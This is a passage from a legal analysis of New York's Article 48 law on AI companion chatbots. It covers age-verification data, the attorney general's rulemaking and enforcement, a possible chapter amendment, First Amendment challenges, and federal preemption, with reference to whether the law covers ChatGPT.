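The signed text partly supports them. It limits how operators can use age-check data, requires them to delete it, and provides an alternative to giving the operator an identity document. But checking age without identifying someone isn't always less intrusive. Some people would rather show a driving licence than have software analyse their face. An operator can infer age from old chats without asking for anything new, but it has to examine private conversations. The deletion duty probably wouldn't cover those chats, because the operator didn't collect them to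 check age.

The exception for legal duties could also weaken the promise of deletion. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a summary by lawyers who advise companies on children's privacy, lists records that platforms must keep for at least five years. They include the fact that a user attempted a check, the date, the method that worked, the user's age status and "information collected for compliance with these requirements". If chatbot operators have to keep the same records, they could hold a good deal of information after the check. The exception would let them keep much less if only the permitted methods for checking age apply to them.

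To reduce the number of age checks, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) proposed in its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025) that social media platforms turn off addictive feeds and night-time notifications for everyone, and check a user's age only when she asks to turn them on. Section 1801(1) already allows an assistant to work this way. A user could get help with a spreadsheet without showing her face or passport, but if she wanted the assistant to remember her back pain, she would have to decide whether that was worth an age check.

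## What could narrow the law's reach

The plain wording of section 1800(5) covers ChatGPT, but only as long as that wording stands and New York can enforce it. The attorney general could interpret the definition narrowly, the Legislature could rewrite it, a court could block it, or Congress could override it. By early December 2026 nobody had excluded ChatGPT from the law, though there were signs that the Legislature would postpone the start date.

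### Rules from the attorney general

In the New York State Senate's final text, section 1803 lets the attorney general make rules "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" the article. Section 1800(8)(h) also lets her add features that simulate companionship or deceive minors to the list of restricted features, but not remove any. The Legislature gave her no express power to exempt a product.

New York agencies may fill gaps in a statute, but their rules can't contradict it. A rule that declared general-purpose assistants outside the definition would probably be invalid, because the definition's first sentence describes them and section 1801(2) already sets out the exemptions. Such a rule might still last for years, because someone would have to sue to overturn it and the companies it helped would have no reason to. Parents might sue, but they could struggle to show standing, the legal right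 to bring the case.

She has more freedom to define "ongoing" and "adaptive", because the Legislature did not define them. But even if a rule limited "ongoing" to exchanges across sessions, the law would still cover ChatGPT, because it saves chats. The rules most useful to OpenAI would probably keep ChatGPT covered but make compliance easier, for example by defining flattery or by letting an assistant use an old message about an allergy to warn a child.

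The act allowed her office to start making rules as soon as Hochul signed it. News coverage through early December mentions no proposal. New York normally requires sixty days of public comment, so even a rule proposed then could not become final before February unless her office used its emergency procedure.

Enforcement policy could narrow the law's reach more in practice, because only the attorney general can sue under Article 48. She could announce that for the first year her office would pursue only companion apps. OpenAI would then face little immediate risk, but the definition would stay the same. A later attorney general could drop the policy and, within the usual time limits, sue over what ChatGPT had done while it was in effect.

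Nothing suggests that James wants such a policy. On 17 November she announced an AI enforcement unit that will help enforce the chatbot law and several others, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The office is still hiring for it. A small team with several laws to enforce will probably put the gravest cases, such as a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide, ahead of cases about excessive compliments. Those priorities wouldn't exclude ChatGPT, given what the Raine family and eight states allege about it.

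### The June date and a possible amendment

*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), a local news report, says the attorney general's office listed S9051B among its laws when announcing the unit and gave a start date of June 2027, but the date in the signed text is 1 January.

A common practice in New York would explain the difference. Before signing a bill, the governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders. She then signs the original text on the understanding that the Legislature will pass the changes in a second bill, called a chapter amendment, usually early in the next session. MultiState pointed out in June that Governor Hochul could do this with the year's AI bills.

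These amendments can change much more than a date. According to JD Supra's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*, chapter amendments significantly narrowed the LOADinG Act, a 2024 law on automated decisions by state agencies. JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that Hochul reportedly signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's law on the most advanced AI models, after agreeing with legislators on amendments for January 2026.

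The June date is most likely the result of an agreement to postpone Article 48. The attorney general's office helped write the bill and will enforce it, so it would be odd for the office to get the date wrong by five months. Earlier wording of the bill would not explain the date either, because it would have started the law in April. Bot Mutiny also found a report of 1 June and an approval memo that might record such a deal. But *New York sets child safety rules for AI chatbots*, Levy and LaCasse all gave 1 January as the start date on the day of the signing, and no news report describes an agreed amendment.

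A postponement would not by itself change the definition, so ChatGPT would be a covered AI companion in June for the same reasons as in January. But a bill to change the date would give the Business Council and Tech:NYC a chance to ask for other changes, perhaps an exemption for education. Legislators could exclude ChatGPT by deleting the first sentence of section 1800(5) and applying the article only to AI companions in the 2025 sense. Supporters seem to have expected such pressure, since The Tech Oversight Project urged Hochul in June to sign the bill "as passed".

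The Legislature doesn't convene until 6 January, so unless it holds a special session, the law will take effect on 1 January, before anyone can postpone it. Legislators can backdate an amendment, and the attorney general is unlikely to sue over conduct before the start date her own office gave. A cautious operator would still prepare for 1 January, because a press release is not a legal defence. If the start does move to June, the detailed age-check rules under Article 45 should already be in effect, and operators may never need the fallback standard in section 1804(1).

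### The First Amendment objections

News coverage through early December mentions no suit against Article 48. A suit would not be surprising, since NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has recently gone to court over two other New York laws. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced the group's 13 November suit against a law that makes websites display warnings written by the state. NetChoice argues that this law forces companies to speak, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that the group relies on a court order blocking a similar measure in Colorado. That argument applies only partly to Article 48, which mostly forbids outputs instead of dictating them.

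The other suit is more closely related to the chatbot law. Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, reported that NetChoice wants to block the SAFE for Kids Act, whose age-check methods Article 48 borrows. Even if NetChoice wins, the chatbot law would still require age checks, because the general standard in section 1804(1) applies whenever the Article 45 rules are not in effect.

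The free-speech case against chatbot laws predates Article 48. *Same old playbook, new target*, from the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), criticized an earlier New York bill, S 5668. That bill would have made every user prove their age before chatting and fined companies for misleading or harmful replies that led to harm. Article 48 does neither, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to it, but FIRE's underlying argument still does. FIRE argues that a chatbot's replies deserve protection because of the rights of the developer who designs it and the user who chooses what to ask, so the chatbot needs no rights of its own.

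On that view, paragraph (c), on personal opinions, may be the hardest part of the law to defend. It stops an assistant from giving its own view on, say, the voting age to users who haven't proved their age, even a forty-year-old who asks for it. A challenger would call this a content-based restriction on political speech. The state would answer that users can still get the same information and lose only the pretence that software has opinions.

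According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC objects that vague language raises First Amendment concerns. A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, and courts demand more precision when it restricts speech. "Flattery" is an obvious term to challenge. A company that can't tell praise from flattery may remove both, depriving children of replies the law wasn't meant to restrict. The attorney general could weaken this argument by defining the term in a rule.

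### How the wide definition helps a challenger

Courts can strike down a law as overbroad if it restricts a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may properly restrict. Because Article 48 covers general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, a court has to consider its effect on history tutors, coding help and adults asking about the news. Each ordinary use the definition covers strengthens the challenger's overbreadth argument. If the law applied only to companion apps, the state would mostly be defending limits on simulated girlfriends and best friends.

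The state would also have to explain why it needed so wide a definition. New York's 2025 law and California's law both have narrower definitions, and a challenger could cite them as proof that legislators knew how to protect children while restricting less speech. New York's best answer is the evidence that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than companion apps, and that some teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support.

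However, a broad law is harder to strike down as a whole on free-speech grounds, because the challenger must address its full range of applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent back two challenges to state social media laws because the lower courts had looked mainly at a few familiar uses, such as Facebook's news feed. A challenge to all of Article 48 would have to cover romantic chatbots as well as spreadsheet helpers, and the ban on encouraging suicide as well as the ban on compliments. A company could avoid this by challenging the law only as it applies to its own assistant.

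### What New York would answer

The state would first reply that Article 48 regulates product design. The statute defines unsafe features as "design features", but nine of the twelve paragraphs describe outputs that a chatbot generates, which makes them look a lot like rules about speech. The memory rule is easier to defend as design regulation because it limits what the software does with a child's information without restricting the wording of its replies.

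The closest ruling on chatbot speech somewhat helps New York. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. The ruling is preliminary and came in a suit for damages over one death. A state law that forbids whole categories of reply in advance raises a different problem, and other judges may well treat words that a person reads and responds to as speech.

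New York would also rely on its interest in protecting minors. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. States can meet this standard more easily than strict scrutiny, which requires the least restrictive means available.

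The decision strongly supports age checks before sexually explicit chat, but it supports the rest of Article 48 much less. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, so a state may ask adults for proof of age before they see it. That reasoning does not readily extend to an opinion on the voting age, which a fifteen-year-old has a right to hear, or to a compliment about her essay, which is not obscene.

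For speech of that kind, a challenger would cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court held that a state can't create a new category of forbidden speech just for minors, and it faulted California's studies for showing correlation but not causation. The research on emotional dependence has a similar weakness, and most of it concerns adults, though the experiments on sycophancy are better evidence of causation.

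New York will probably keep its restrictions on suicide, self-harm and sexual content, but could well lose the one on personal opinions. The outcome for the restrictions on flattery and simulated feelings is harder to predict, because it depends largely on whether a court sees those behaviors as speech or as deceptive product features.

### What a ruling would do to the definition

The act's severability clause requires courts to confine a ruling to the invalid part and leave the rest in force. If a court struck down the restriction on opinions, ChatGPT would still be a covered AI companion, and its operator would have to follow the other eleven restrictions.

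A ruling against the definition itself would matter more. If a court removed the first sentence of section 1800(5), only the sentence about AI companions would remain. That sentence makes little sense on its own, since it describes the term as "not limited to" AI companions, but a court could read it as covering only them. OpenAI could then make all the arguments for excluding ChatGPT that it can make under the 2025 law.

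A court could reach nearly the same result without striking down any part of the law. Judges prefer a reading that avoids a constitutional problem if the text allows it. The narrower reading, in which "ongoing" and "adaptive" imply a continuing relationship, looks weak given the wording, but a judge who thought the broad reading violated the First Amendment would find it more attractive. A federal appeals court that was unsure could ask New York's highest court what the words mean.

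A trade group trying to overturn the law has a strong incentive to argue that it covers ChatGPT, while OpenAI might argue that it doesn't if the attorney general sued the company. An early injunction would normally protect only the companies that sued or the members of a group that sued for them, so a small tutoring company outside the case might still have to comply.

### The president's order and Congress

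According to AI Agent Store's *Ethics & Safety Weekly AI News* (2026), President Trump's 2025 executive order told the US attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Department of Commerce to identify targets, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider disclosure standards that would override conflicting state rules. States that don't comply also risk losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. StateScoop overstates the order's effect by describing it as "banning states from enforcing" their AI laws, because a president can't suspend a state statute by order. Hochul signed both the RAISE Act and Article 48 after the order came out.

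AI Agent Store also notes that the order seeks to spare children's online safety. But that exception belongs to the part of the order on what the administration should propose to Congress, and it doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. New York would call Article 48 a law to protect children. Because the definition is wide, the task force could answer that the law restricts what mass-market assistants may do for any adult who hasn't proved their age.

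Only Congress or existing federal law can displace the statute, and Congress has so far declined to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a block on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* mentions that state attorneys general lobbied for the removal. When the idea returned that November, James led another group of attorneys general against it, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), while OpenAI, Google and Meta were calling for national standards. The latest proposal, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in mid-November 2026, StateScoop reported. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to start again.

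The federal GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, defines an "AI chatbot" as roughly any service that takes open-ended input and composes replies that its developer hasn't fully determined in advance. ChatGPT easily fits that definition, so OpenAI would have to check its users' ages. The bill's harshest rule, a ban for minors, would cover only "AI companions", which are chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Whether ChatGPT belongs in that narrower group would again depend on what OpenAI designed it to do. New York's law, by contrast, uses one wide definition for all its restrictions.

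The SAFE Bots Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, covers chatbots whether or not they offer companionship, but its requirements are much lighter. Companies would mainly have to tell minors that they are talking to AI, give them crisis information and suggest breaks. As introduced, the bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on the matters it covers. How much of Article 48 New York could still enforce under such a clause would depend on how a court defined those "matters". If they included everything a chatbot may say to a child, OpenAI could still fall under New York's definition but have to follow almost none of the twelve restrictions.
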